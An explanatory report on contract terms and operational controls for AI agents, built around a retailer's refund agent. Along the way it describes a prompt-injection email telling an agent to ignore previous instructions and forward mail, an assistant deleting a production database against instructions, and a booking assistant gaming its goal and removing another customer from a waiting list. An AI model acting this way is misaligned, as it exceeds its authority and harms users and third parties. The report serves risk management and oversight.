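# Contractual and operational limits on AI agents that act outside expected parameters

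## What it means for an agent to act outside expected parameters

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions in other systems to reach a goal. For example, an agent can issue a refund to a shopper, whereas a chatbot can only explain how refunds work. Organisations now let agents issue payments, change records and send messages, and sometimes an agent does something that nobody expected or allowed. Lawyers, security agencies and engineers have proposed ways to prevent such actions or decide who pays for them, but they disagree about which control to rely on most.

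The *customer* is the organisation that buys and uses the agent. The *supplier* is the company that sells the agent or the model inside it, though the agent and the model often come from different companies. An *out-of-bounds action* is anything the agent does outside what the customer and supplier expected or allowed. The definition covers unexpected actions as well as forbidden ones because an agent can do harm that no rule mentions.

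### A retailer's refund agent

Take a retailer that uses an agent to deal with complaints about orders. The retailer has set these limits:

| Refund on one order | What the agent may do |
| --- | --- |
| Up to $200 | Pay it alone, up to $5,000 a day in total |
| Between $200 and $1,000 | Ask a person first |
| Above $1,000 | Never pay it |

Working alone, the agent could pay 25 refunds of $200 in a day, and a 26th would break the daily total.

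The retailer is the customer. It bought the agent from a software company, which pays a model developer for the language model, so the retailer may have a contract with only one of its two suppliers. Shoppers are not party to either contract. They never agreed to the retailer's limits and usually cannot see them, but they can lose or gain money when the agent makes a mistake. The Singapore government's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026) describes a longer supply chain, with separate roles for the companies that provide platforms and tools. One organisation can also have several roles, as the retailer would if it built its own agent.

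A similar case has already happened. Digital Today reported an account by Suja Viswesan, a cybersecurity executive at IBM, of a customer-service agent that ignored the refund policy and approved refunds on its own. This is a single anecdote, so it doesn't show how often that happens.

### How an agent works, and why its steps vary

Suppose a shopper writes that an $80 kettle arrived cracked. The agent's software gives the model the shopper's message, the retailer's instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with a *tool call*, which is a single request to another system, in this case to look up order 123. The order system returns the item, price and delivery date, and the software adds them to the model's input. The model then produces the next step, which might be a question to the shopper or a second tool call, such as "refund order 123, $80". The cycle repeats until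 the model treats the job as finished or hands it to a person. The whole sequence of steps on one task is the *execution path*.

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) lists four components that shape the path an agent takes: the model, the "harness" of instructions and guardrails around it, the tools, and the environment where the agent runs. For example, a model without a refund tool can recommend a refund but cannot issue one.

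An agent's next step depends on the result of the last one, whereas in an older refund program, a programmer wrote every branch beforehand. Anthropic gives the example of an agent filing receipts from a business trip. The expense system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent has no record of the cap, so it asks whether it should fetch the expense policy before trying again, a step nobody had scripted.

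Chance adds to the variation, since a language model can give different outputs for the same input. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this variation by running agents on the same task several times. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, because its outcome is predictable. An agent scores 0.64 if it succeeds nine times in ten, and zero if it succeeds half the time.

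They also compared the paths. One measure counts the steps that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one run into another, then divides by the length of the longer run. Suppose the refund agent looks up the order, checks the policy and pays on one run, but skips the policy check on the next. The runs differ by one step in three, so their consistency is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. Both may end in the same correct refund, but an auditor would care that the second run skipped the policy check.

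Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Newer models have come out since, so that gap may have changed. The study also left out deliberate attacks, so its scores don't measure how reliable agents are under attack.

Morgan Lewis' *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation (Part 2)* (2025) attributes the strain on standard contracts to agents that "adapt and evolve in real time". This is slightly imprecise, because the model itself usually stays the same from one task to the next. The text it receives changes, and from time to time the supplier switches to a different version of the model.

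### Permission and intention

Software usually lets an agent do more than the customer wants it to do. The law firm Bristows says contracts need to address cases where a system "acts within its technical permissions but outside the customer's intended scope". Its lawyers suggest defining which kinds of action are in scope, because a warranty that the software will match its specification is hard to apply when one input can produce several outputs.

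*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), by six cyber security agencies from five countries, describes a hypothetical but plausible case. An organisation lets an agent install software patches and gives it broad write access to the file system to make this easy. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. Every permission works as configured, but the organisation loses the records it would need to investigate.

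IMDA separates two things that a customer can adjust. An agent's *action-space* is the range of actions it can take, which depends on its tools and its permissions for them. Its *autonomy* is how much it can decide for itself about how to reach the goal. The refund agent has a small action-space and a fair amount of autonomy, since it must judge whether a blurry photograph shows a cracked kettle. If the retailer's limits hold, the agent working alone can lose at most $5,000 a day, but the limits don't make any particular refund more likely to be correct.

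### Four kinds of out-of-bounds action

The clearest kind is an action the agent was told not to take. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database, the live data on which a service runs, despite instructions not to. The refund agent would do the same kind of thing if it paid out $1,200. Paying $400 without approval would also count, because IMDA treats skipping a required approval as an unauthorised action.

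An agent can also take a permitted action with a wrong value. The Singapore framework describes agents "calling the right tools with the wrong input" and treats the results as errors, distinct from breaches of authority. If the refund agent pays $180 for an item that cost $18, it has used the right tool on the right order. The payment is under $200, so none of the retailer's limits blocks it.

Some harm appears only when permitted actions add up. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that agents may chain tools or actions in unanticipated sequences, turning minor errors into major ones. For example, a fraudster could open 25 accounts and report 25 damaged orders at $200 each. If the agent pays every claim, each refund is within the limit per order, the day's total is exactly $5,000, and a reviewer who opened any one of the files would probably see an ordinary complaint.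 Harm can also build up without fraud. In an example from IMDA, an agent managing a supply chain invents an inventory figure, and later steps use it to reorder far too much or too little stock.

Finally, a hostile outsider can plant instructions in text that the agent will read, an attack known as *prompt injection*. The model receives both its instructions and its working material as text, so it can treat a sentence in the material as an instruction. In Anthropic's example, an agent searching an inbox reads an email telling it to ignore its previous instructions and forward the last ten messages to an attacker. The refund agent reads whatever shoppers write, so any complaint could contain such an attack. Anthropic trains its models to recognise these attacks, monitors live traffic for them and has outside testers attack its systems. It still tells customers that the safeguards are no guarantee,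 and as a supplier it has little commercial reason to overstate that weakness.

The kinds overlap. Prompt injection is a cause, and the resulting action may be a forbidden $1,200 refund or a $150 refund that looks normal. Real incidents are also not always easy to classify. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on a news report about an AI assistant that had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted timeframe. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. The user had wanted a class and had not explicitly approved any of this. The agency called it *specification gaming*, meaning that an agent reaches the stated objective in a way that defeats the intention behind it. Whether the assistant broke a limit depends on whose limits count: the user's, the gym's, or those of the customer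 who lost a place on the list and had no say.

Frequency is a poor guide to which of these failures deserve the most attention. Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score as one minus the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity. An agent that breaks a rule in 4% of tasks, always at the lowest severity weight (0.25), scores 0.99. So does an agent that breaks a rule in 1% of tasks, always at the highest weight (1.0), but few retailers would consider the two equally acceptable. The researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability average because averaging hides rare disasters.

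### The comparison with hiring a consultant

A customer can manage these risks with contractual and operational tools. A contract can oblige a supplier to repay a $1,200 refund, but it cannot keep the money from leaving the account, as a block in the payment software can. The block may fail, however, and it does not determine who would then bear the loss.

Using an agent is a little like hiring a consultant, who might write a report, supply staff to work under the client's close direction, or run a managed service. The risk depends on how much control the consultant has. A bad recommendation in a report does no damage until the client acts on it. Staff under close direction work in the client's systems, but the client gives the orders and can correct them quickly. In a managed service, the consultant runs the work and the client mostly sees results, so mistakes take effect before the client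 hears of them. The client therefore has good reason to want the consultant to be responsible for the outcome. Mayer Brown (2026) describes a similar range for firms that install AI systems, starting with "assist" deals in which the firm follows the client's direction and commits to no outcome.

The refund agent is hard to place on this scale. It works inside the retailer's systems and under the retailer's rules, like directed staff, but as with a managed service, nobody at the retailer sees most refunds before they go out. The comparison is also somewhat too generous to the agent, because a temporary worker who had paid 25 identical claims in one morning would probably tell someone, and an agent may not. IMDA points out that agents also work so fast that overseers may struggle to catch an unauthorised action before it does harm.

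People who place the agent at different points on that scale want different controls. Some would buy it as a service and write its limits into the contract, much as Mayer Brown (2026) proposes defining the service as the tasks the provider takes on. Others would leave responsibility with the customer, who decides what the agent may access. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026) warns that customers already bear the risk of an agent's actions under many technology agreements. A third group would enforce the limits in software outside the model, so that a $1,200 refund fails regardless of the model's output. A fourth expects some bad actions to get past any preset limit, so it relies on monitoring the agent as it works and referring doubtful cases to a person who can stop it.

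## The case for buying an agent as a service with written limits

Lawyers who favor buying the refund agent as a service oppose the contract that usually comes with it. Suppliers sell most business software as *software as a service* (SaaS), which means they host the program while the customer pays a subscription and takes responsibility for its own use of the program. Mayer Brown's *Contracting for Agentic AI Solutions* (2026) accepts that this often makes sense for a tool that only makes suggestions, because someone at the customer decides whether to act on them, but nobody at the retailer makes that decision when the refund agent pays a shopper $150.

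The law firm Mayer Brown proposes adapting the terms of business process outsourcing contracts to work that software does. Under these contracts, a company hires a contractor to run a function such as payroll with the contractor's own staff. The terms already cover what those staff may decide, how to measure their work and who pays for their mistakes.

The supplier of a ready-made agent chooses the model and writes most of its instructions, while the customer can often change very little. Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026) states that whoever has the right and the practical ability to make a decision should generally bear more of the risk. Putting that risk on the supplier also gives it a stronger incentive to prevent failures. If the retailer absorbs every bad refund, the supplier's main reason to prevent them is the fear of losing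 a customer. If the supplier pays for breaches, it also saves money by preventing them, and one fix can protect all its customers.

There is also a commercial argument. In *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* (2026), Faegre Drinker asks how customers can rely on agents when the developers refuse to take responsibility for how the agents perform. An agent saves money mainly because nobody has to check each step, so a contract that leaves all the checking to the customer removes much of the benefit. Faegre Drinker describes two remedies. The supplier could sell resolved complaints instead of software, use the agent to do the work, and remain responsible for quality like any other service company. Alternatively, the two sides could keep the subscription and add performance terms. Mayer Brown expects a hybrid of this second kind.

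### The tasks and the agent's authority

Under a SaaS contract, the service is access to a platform. If the refund agent refunds $1,200 for a kettle while the platform runs normally, the supplier has delivered what it promised. Mayer Brown would instead define the service as the tasks the supplier agrees to complete using agents. The retailer's contract might describe it as "answering complaints about damaged, late and missing orders, and paying the refunds that this contract allows". A refund that the contract doesn't allow then counts as a failure of the service.

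Vorys' *Agentic AI*, a note from another US law firm, recommends that this service description also list the systems the agent will read from and the kinds of decision it will make. Its sample definition of an agent includes software that acts "with or without contemporaneous human instruction". With that wording, a supplier would struggle to argue that an action nobody requested falls outside the contract.

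The next limit is the *delegation of authority*, the list of decisions the agent may and may not make. In Mayer Brown's example, an agent may offer a customer an on-site service call but may not offer refunds or accept liability for claims. The retailer wants its agent to handle some refunds, so its list needs amounts. *Agentic AI*, by the New Zealand law firm Buddle Findlay, adds that the contract should cover how the customer grants and withdraws authority. During a wave of fraud, for instance, the retailer may want to cut the $200 limit to $50 the same day, without negotiating an amendment.

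Mayer Brown's *policy guardrails* govern how the agent uses its authority. For example, the refund agent might have to check the order record before every payment and send money only to the card that paid for the order. The guardrails also include *escalation triggers*, the conditions under which the agent must stop and let a person decide. Mayer Brown advises customers to settle the exact threshold for each trigger.

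Vorys offers a scheme for sorting actions into four levels:

| Level | What the agent may do | Possible use by the retailer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous | Carry out the action | Refund $80 for a cracked kettle |
| Human approval | Carry it out once a person agrees | Refund $400 |
| Recommend | Suggest it, but leave a person to carry it out | Close a shopper's account for fraud |
| Prohibited | Neither suggest it nor carry it out | Refund $1,200 |

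Vorys also gives examples of things an agent should never do, such as communicating with a regulator, changing security controls or accepting another company's online terms on the customer's behalf. A retailer could easily overlook the last. An agent that books a collection through a courier's website may have to click "I agree" to complete the booking.

### A clause for the refund agent

The delegation and the guardrails together form an *operating-boundary clause*, a contract term that sets out what the agent may do alone, what needs approval and what it may never do. For the refund agent, a short one might read:

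> 1. The Agent may pay a refund without approval if total refunds on that order stay at or below $200 and the Agent's unapproved refunds in any 24 hours stay at or below $5,000.
> 2. The Agent must stop and obtain approval from an employee whom the Customer has named before it pays a refund that (a) would exceed either limit in paragraph 1, or (b) would be the third in 30 days to the same address or payment card. No reply means no approval.
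> 3. The Agent must never bring total refunds on an order above $1,000 or above the price the shopper paid, change its own limits, or accept legal liability for the Customer.
> 4. If the Agent cannot tell which paragraph applies, it must pay nothing and refer the case to a named employee.
> 5. Nothing in a shopper's message can change these limits.
> 6. The Supplier warrants that the Agent will keep to this clause. The Customer may lower any limit by written notice and may suspend the Agent at any time.

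Much of this wording closes gaps in the retailer's original table. The limits apply to total refunds on an order because an agent could otherwise pay $1,200 as six refunds of $200. The daily limit covers any 24 hours because a calendar-day limit would let the agent pay $5,000 just before midnight and another $5,000 just after. Capping refunds at the price paid would stop a $180 refund on an $18 item. Paragraph 2(b) would catch a fraudster who reuses a card, but not one who uses 25 cards and 25 addresses.

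A vaguer clause might read, "The Agent may issue reasonable refunds in line with the Customer's usual practice." If the agent refunds $400 for a coffee machine that arrived broken, the retailer may have wanted a person to review a refund of that size, but the supplier can reply that the refund was reasonable because the shopper was owed the money. The clause also doesn't specify whether "reasonable" applies to each refund or to the day's total, so 25 identical claims of $200 might all pass. It names nobody to ask in a doubtful case. The remedies in the rest of the contract depend on a breach, so the retailer would have to show that a refund was unreasonable before it could use any of them.

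Under the precise clause, the agent may pay $150 based on an obviously fake photograph, because the amount is within its authority. The vague clause has the advantage of forbidding that payment, because it would not be "reasonable". A contract can combine numerical limits with a general standard of care for decisions within them.

### Warranties and service levels

Outsourcing contracts usually set that standard with a *warranty*, a promise that gives the customer a remedy if the supplier breaks it. Contractors commonly promise professional, diligent work that meets industry standards, whereas many SaaS suppliers provide AI products "as is". Mayer Brown would apply the outsourcing warranty both to the people who build and maintain the agent and to the agent's work, as if people had done it. If a careful employee would have rejected the fake photograph, the supplier has broken this warranty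 even though the refund was under $200.

In a second warranty, the supplier promises that the service will comply with the law and conform "in material respects" to the delegation and guardrails. This wording paraphrases Mayer Brown's proposal in ordinary contract language. The phrase "in material respects" leaves some room for trivial slips. A refund of $200.40 after a currency conversion would probably not be a breach, but a $1,200 refund almost certainly would.

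Vorys suggests that the supplier commit to operating the service so that the agent "cannot knowingly exceed" its authorisation or monetary limit. The commitment is useful, but "knowingly" weakens it because people disagree about whether a language model knows anything. A supplier could defend the $1,200 refund by arguing that the model had misread the order. The retailer would do better to ask for the same commitment without "knowingly".

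Neither warranty promises perfect decisions, and Mayer Brown tells customers that suppliers will generally refuse to do so. A *service level agreement* should cover ordinary errors by setting measurable targets. SaaS targets mostly concern availability, such as 99.99% uptime, and an agent can meet them while making expensive mistakes. Mayer Brown would set targets for outcomes instead: 99% of invoices processed correctly against the purchase order, 99% of support tickets handled within the agreed time, or fewer than 1% of the agent's own actions leading to consumer complaints. If the supplier misses a target, the customer gets a service credit, usually a discount on its bill.

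The last of those measures would work badly for refunds, since few shoppers complain about receiving too much money. An accuracy target suits the retailer better, but it treats a $10 error and a $1,000 error alike. If the agent handles 2,000 complaints a month, a 99% target allows 20 wrong decisions. If all 20 are unapproved refunds and the $200 limit holds, they cost the retailer at most $4,000, but without that limit the loss has no fixed maximum.

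Mayer Brown notes that a supplier may want service credits to be the customer's only remedy for poor performance. The retailer should resist this for breaches of the operating boundary. Otherwise, if the agent issues a $1,200 refund that breaches the boundary, the retailer might receive only a small discount as compensation.

### Trial running and acceptance tests

Before the agent handles real money, the retailer can ask for what Morgan Lewis calls *shadow-mode operation*, in which the agent works on real complaints alongside the staff but its decisions have no effect. The retailer compares the refunds the agent would have paid with those the staff did pay, and can repeat the comparison when the supplier changes something. A shadow run gives only limited evidence about longer tasks, because the agent's payments and messages are never sent and it doesn't see what results or replies they would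 have produced.

One successful demonstration is even weaker evidence. Mayer Brown's June guidance proposes acceptance tests that measure statistical performance on an agreed set of cases. Suppose an agent decides 90% of complaints correctly. It would pass a test on a single complaint nine times in ten, but it would pass a test requiring at least 99 correct decisions on 100 independent complaints only about once in 3,000 attempts.

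Rare breaches are harder to find this way. An agent that breaks its limits on 1% of tasks still has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 test cases without a breach. If it then handled 2,000 complaints a month, it would break its limits about 20 times a month. A clean test result is therefore no reason to give up the remedies for breach.

### Indemnity and its exceptions

An *indemnity* is a promise to cover the other party's losses from claims by outsiders. In many SaaS contracts, it covers little more than claims that the software infringes someone's intellectual property. Mayer Brown suggests that customers seek a wider indemnity that covers claims arising when the agent acts on its own in breach of the delegation or the guardrails. Under that indemnity, if the refund agent sent one shopper's address to another and the first shopper sued the retailer, the supplier would have to defend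 the claim and pay for it.

In the case of the $1,200 refund, the retailer itself has lost money and no outsider is suing, so it would normally claim for breach of warranty. Vorys' sample indemnity may help in both cases, because it covers "losses" and "regulatory penalties" as well as claims. It applies when an unauthorised action results from the supplier's breach of contract or from a failure of safeguards under the supplier's control. With either remedy, the retailer may recover less because of a *liability cap*, the most that one party must pay the other under the contract.

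To make the wider indemnity acceptable, Mayer Brown proposes three exceptions, which it advises the customer to offer before the supplier asks:

- **The customer configured the agent wrongly.** An employee of the retailer might type $2,000 instead of $200 into the settings.
- **The customer supplied faulty data.** The retailer's order system might list an $18 item at $180.
- **A person approved the action.** The agent might refer a $900 refund to an employee, who approves it.

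These are fair in principle, since the retailer controls its own settings, data and staff, but in practice they give the two sides plenty to argue about. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* summarises a report in which AIUC, an AI insurance company, expects disputes where the business blames the developer and the developer replies that the business misconfigured the agent.

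The approval exception can also undermine the purpose of asking a person to approve cases. If the agent refers hundreds of cases a day with one-line summaries, employees will approve most of them without much thought, and every approval moves the risk back to the retailer. The retailer could ask for the exception to apply only when the agent showed the employee the order, the amount and the evidence. It would also be sensible to limit the first exception to settings that the supplier explained in its documentation.

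### Decision logs and audit

The side with worse records will probably lose the argument about configuration. Mayer Brown therefore recommends requiring the supplier to keep a structured, legible log of every decision the agent makes, and giving the customer the right to audit it. Its June guidance lists what the customer should be able to see, including the agent's tool use, instructions, model version and any signs that its behaviour is drifting. It also recommends setting how long the supplier must keep the records and preserving access for a reasonable time after the contract ends. Clifford Chance warns that, without explicit rights, a customer may be unable to obtain logs or the supplier's cooperation in an investigation.

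Logs of an agent's actions don't necessarily explain its reasoning. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US federal agencies, adopted a standard clause for AI purchases that took effect on October 19, 2026. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) reports that the clause requires a summary of an agent's recorded intermediate actions and warns that this is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". To prove a breach of the $1,000 ceiling, the retailer only needs to show what the agent paid and whether anyone approved it. The model's reasons matter more under the general standard of care, where the retailer has to show that the agent decided badly.

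### Security terms and notices

Logs are also of little use if they don't show whether the agent or an employee acted. Stoel Rives' *Securing and Contracting Agentic AI* recommends giving each agent a unique identity, separate from those of developers and users. If the refund agent logs in with an employee's account, the payment records won't show which of them paid the $1,200. The firm also advises using tokens, digital passes that expire quickly, instead of fixed passwords, so that a thief who copies one has little time to use it.

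Stoel Rives' third recommendation is *least privilege*, which means giving an agent only the permissions its current task needs. The refund agent needs to read the disputed order and pay a refund on it, but not to edit prices or download the whole customer list. Mayer Brown's June guidance would put these measures in the contract, along with tests of the agent's resistance to prompt injection. It also warns against applying one rule to every agent, because human review may be essential for decisions about staff records but counterproductive in software that must block an intrusion within seconds.

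The supplier will often learn of a problem before the customer does, so the contract needs deadlines for telling the customer. The GSA clause requires a contractor to report a material violation within 72 hours, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. That may be too slow for the retailer, whose refund agent could pay out $15,000 in that time without exceeding its daily limit. The retailer therefore has reason to ask for notice within hours.

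Buyers also need notice when the model changes, because an agent that passed its tests with one model may behave differently with the next. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that contractors must give notice within seven days of a material change that weakens guardrails or degrades performance. As Zava points out, the seven days run from when the contractor identifies the change, so the agency may hear of it only after it has taken effect.

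Zava finds more practical value in the clause's trial period. Before replacing a model, the contractor must use reasonable efforts to let the agency try the successor while the old model still works, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The retailer could use such a period to run its test complaints through both models and compare the refunds.

This protection is weaker when another company controls the model's retirement. The contractor then need only pass on that company's notice within five business days and make best efforts to arrange access to the successor. The retailer's supplier is in that position because it pays a developer for the model. In a recent example from Zava, Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice on September 30, 2026, that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

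### The right to suspend the agent

A *suspension right*, often called a kill switch, lets the customer stop the agent at once. Morgan Lewis describes contracts in which the customer may do so if the agent behaves unpredictably or creates a compliance risk, even if the supplier disagrees. Without that last provision, the agent might keep paying refunds while the companies debated whether its behaviour was unpredictable.

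The GSA clause moved in the same direction during drafting. Will reports that the June draft let the government suspend use "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed", while the final version allows suspension "at any time". The government no longer has to show a performance problem first. The drafted refund clause follows the final version for the same reason.

Stoel Rives would let both sides use the right immediately if the agent presents a safety risk, and on short notice if it operates outside its guardrails. This has some merit because a supplier might notice an attack on several customers before any of them does. But the retailer could then lose its agent on a busy Monday, and Stoel Rives advises customers to plan for continuing the work without it.

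Most problems don't warrant suspending the agent. Morgan Lewis describes *severity tiers*, which set the supplier's response time according to how serious a failure is. The retailer might allow two working days to correct a badly worded apology but demand a response within an hour to any refund above $1,000. Some contracts also set a *retraining window*, a period in which the supplier must update or retrain the model if a material problem appears. The supplier may be unable to retrain the model if someone else owns it, so the clause should also let the supplier comply by changing the agent's instructions or tools.

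### When an integrator builds the agent

These terms fit most easily when one supplier designs and runs the agent. Many companies instead hire an *integrator*, a consultancy or technology firm that uses other companies' tools to build agents inside the customer's systems. Mayer Brown's June guidance divides an integrator's promises into four groups: finishing the project, keeping the system running, the agent's own performance, and results for the business. An integrator can readily promise to deliver documentation on time, but it will want far more conditions on a promise that the agent will cut the cost of handling complaints, because that also depends on the retailer's data and staff.

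Mayer Brown would have the contract list these dependencies, so that the parties can tell who caused a missed target. When the customer fails to do its part, the firm would excuse the integrator only if the integrator reports the problem promptly, reduces its effects where commercially reasonable, continues the unaffected work and shows that the customer's failure was the cause.

Responsibility still follows control, but it is harder to tell who has control. If the retailer insists on a particular model against the integrator's advice, the integrator will want relief when that model fails. If the integrator chose the model and designed the workflow, the retailer will expect it to take responsibility for the result. Mayer Brown concedes that many failures have causes outside either party's complete control, such as a third company changing its model. For these deals it relies more on governance,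 including an agreed process for deciding who can suspend the agent, reduce its authority or return to an earlier version. The outsourcing model is therefore weakest for customers that assemble their own agents from general-purpose tools, because they have taken over much of the contractor's role.

### Whether a supplier can warrant a probabilistic system

Suppliers object that they can't promise even that an AI product will match its documentation, because a model's output varies. The outsourcing comparison gives them some support. Morgan Lewis' *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation (Part 1)* observes that outsourcing contractors promise to vet their staff properly but do not accept liability for everything those staff do. Some agent contracts similarly impose duties to train the agent, monitor it and intervene, but do not guarantee specific outcomes.

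Mayer Brown replies that the more precisely a customer defines the agent's authority and guardrails, the more willing a supplier may be to promise that the agent will stay within them. In the refund example, the model will sometimes misjudge whether a blurry photograph shows a cracked kettle, but ordinary code can check whether a refund exceeds $1,000 before any money moves. A supplier that has installed such a check can warrant the ceiling with some confidence, however variable the model's output is. The reply works, but it makes the warranty depend on software outside the model. Buddle Findlay likewise advises that contractual and technical controls need to work together.

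Some suppliers already guarantee narrow results. High-volume customers of Fin, a customer-service agent from the software company Intercom, can join a guarantee programme that pays them $1 million if the agent resolves less than 65% of queries. GARP (2025), an association of risk managers, described a performance guarantee for AI suppliers from the insurer Armilla, backed by a group of reinsurers. Companies would be unlikely to make such offers if they thought AI systems' performance was impossible to predict.

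However, these offers do not show that suppliers will guarantee limits. A refund agent could raise its resolution rate by paying everyone who complained. Intercom's *Fin Guarantee* (2025), a separate money-back offer, returns only what a new customer spent on Fin, so it would not cover the cost of a bad answer.

A narrow scope also makes an agent less adaptable. Faegre Drinker argues that the unpredictability that strains standard contracts also makes agents valuable, since they can adapt to situations nobody scripted. The retailer gives up little by fixing its refund limits, because most complaints are alike and the agent can still choose its questions and wording. A company that wants an agent to "sort out our supplier problems" would give up much more. The case for written limits is therefore strongest for repetitive work with countable outcomes.

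Even then, the customer has to persuade the supplier to sign. Clifford Chance thinks AI-specific terms may be possible for high-value or bespoke projects but may not be available for off-the-shelf tools. GitLaw's *Launching the Agentic MSA* introduces a free model agreement for companies that build agents. That agreement takes the opposite position, treating the agent as a tool that assists human judgement and leaving the customer fully responsible for business decisions. The GSA clause makes the government's terms prevail over any conflicting supplier terms, but few retailers have the government's bargaining power.

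### Whether anyone enforces the clauses

Stoel Rives warns that excellent clauses can create a "Potemkin village", an impressive front with nothing behind it, because the customer feels safe and stops paying attention. Better drafting cannot solve this problem. People file most contracts away and look at them again only when a dispute begins or the contract is about to end. Meanwhile, the supplier changes the model, the retailer connects a new payment system, and the limits in the contract stop matching those in the software. The firm adds that today's best provisions may be obsolete in 12 to 24 months, or even sooner.

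Sweeney (2026) argues in *Why enterprise AI buyers must demand proof before signing*, from experience in enterprise computing, that a contract compensates a customer only after the damage is done. In 2011 a major database supplier stopped developing software for a type of server on which many companies ran their most important systems. The customers had contracts but no alternative to switch to. A suspension right is open to the same criticism if the retailer has dismissed everyone who knew how to handle complaints.

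Sweeney's point applies most to warranties and indemnities, which mainly decide who pays. It applies less to trial runs, separate credentials and notice of model changes, which can prevent harm if someone uses them. Drafting the limits also helps, because the retailer has to choose the numbers that its software will later enforce. Stoel Rives wants the contract to include "hooks", which require the supplier to support the customer's continuing work, such as by providing timely logs and explaining updates. It also recommends independent audits and a review of the terms at least once a year.

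The retailer should count the staff time all of this takes when it works out what the agent saves. The retailer can test the arrangement before signing. Zava suggests retrieving one of the agent's activity summaries during the pilot and looking for what is missing. If the summary doesn't show every refund above $200 and who approved each one, the retailer will have trouble enforcing the clause later.

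## The case for leaving responsibility with the customer

Many retailers will never negotiate a clause like that one. They will sign up for an agent online, on the supplier's standard terms, which make the customer responsible for whatever the agent does. Consumer Reports' *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents*, an account of a workshop at Stanford, paraphrases the supplier's position as "We just provide the tool; you bear all the risk". Suppliers have some good arguments for this position, though it can look like dodging blame.

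### The customer's control over the agent

The retailer decides what the refund agent is for. It could have used the same software to draft replies for its staff to send, but it chose to let the agent pay shoppers. It also set the $200 limit, connected the payment system and decided that nobody would review smaller refunds before they went out. The supplier may not know about any of these choices, and the model's developer is even less likely to. Under Mayer Brown's principle that risk should follow control, responsibility can therefore fall on the retailer, as the customer.

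The retailer also knows things that the supplier can't easily find out, such as how often its shoppers lie about broken kettles. If the supplier paid for every bad refund, the retailer would have less reason to use that knowledge. It could raise the limit from $200 to $1,000, save the wages of the people who used to approve those refunds, and leave the supplier to pay for the extra fraud. Economists call this *moral hazard*, meaning that people take more risks when someone else bears the cost.

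Lawyers who favor the outsourcing model make the same argument about suppliers. Both arguments are sound, so it matters whose carelessness caused the loss. If the retailer picked a foolish limit, the standard terms rightly leave the cost with the retailer. Those terms are much harder to justify if the limit was sensible and the agent ignored it.

### Low prices and many uses

A general-purpose agent might book appointments for a dentist, where a mistake costs very little, and make payments for a bank, where a mistake could cost millions. A supplier that covered both customers' losses at one price would make the dentist subsidise the bank. If each customer bears its own losses, the supplier can sell both the same product cheaply.

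Suppose the retailer pays $2,000 a month, or $24,000 a year, and one customer in 20 loses $150,000 in a given year because of the agent. Covering those losses would cost the supplier an average of $7,500 per customer a year, so it would have to raise its price by about 31% to break even. A retailer that tightly limited its agent would get poor value for the extra money.

The losses could also occur all at once. If the supplier had 1,000 such customers and one faulty update cost each of them $150,000, the bill would be $150 million, against its yearly revenue of $24 million. The supplier would probably go bankrupt, and its promise to pay would be worth little. This is a strong reason for some kind of liability cap, but a weaker one for excusing the supplier altogether, because only the supplier can test an update before releasing it to everyone.

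Anthropic tells consumers that it would not offer its services on the same terms without limits on its liability, and tells businesses that the limits are "an essential basis of the bargain". Lawyers often add such sentences to help a cap survive in court, so they aren't much evidence about prices. Clifford Chance offers stronger evidence in a briefing for customers, where it accepts that there is often a trade-off between the cost of a product and a fair split of liability.

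### Terms for consumers

Individuals and businesses get different terms, even for the same model. Anthropic's consumer terms cover individuals on the Free, Pro and Max plans. Its commercial terms cover the Team and Enterprise plans and the API, which other companies' software uses to access the model. Either set can apply to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, depending on how the user gets access to it.

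Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the user responsible for all "Actions", their term for things the service does on a user's behalf, "such as software manipulation, data processing, and system interactions". Anthropic warns that Actions "may not be error free or operate as you intended" and tells users not to rely on them without checking for themselves. This advice is easier to follow for an answer to a question than for a refund, because the money may be gone before anyone can check.

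Anthropic provides the service and its Actions "as is" and limits its total liability to six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater. Someone paying $20 a month could therefore recover at most $120. Users also agree to indemnify Anthropic against losses related to their use of the service or its Actions. Anthropic acknowledges that some jurisdictions don't allow all of these exclusions, so a consumer may have more rights than the terms suggest.

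### OpenAI's clause on agents

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) apply to both consumers and businesses, and they override the customer's main agreement if the two conflict. The November 13, 2026 version has a section on "dots", OpenAI's name for its autonomous agents. Under it, users decide "what access, authority, and instructions" to give the agents and are responsible for what the agents do. *GPT Must Comply With Usage Policies*, a page from ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to online terms, dates these responsibilities to September 30, 2026.

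The section also requires users to provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting limits and reviewing the agent's actions and messages. If the agent buys things, the user must monitor the accounts it uses and promptly report errors to the bank or payment provider. OpenAI similarly makes users solely responsible for the actions they take through apps that connect ChatGPT to other services, such as a restaurant's booking page.

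A duty to supervise goes further than a disclaimer. If a retailer ran its refund agent on these terms and nobody reviewed the refunds for a month, OpenAI could answer a complaint by pointing to that failure. Customers can at least learn from the clause what they need to do, which they can't from a bare "as is" disclaimer.

### Terms for businesses

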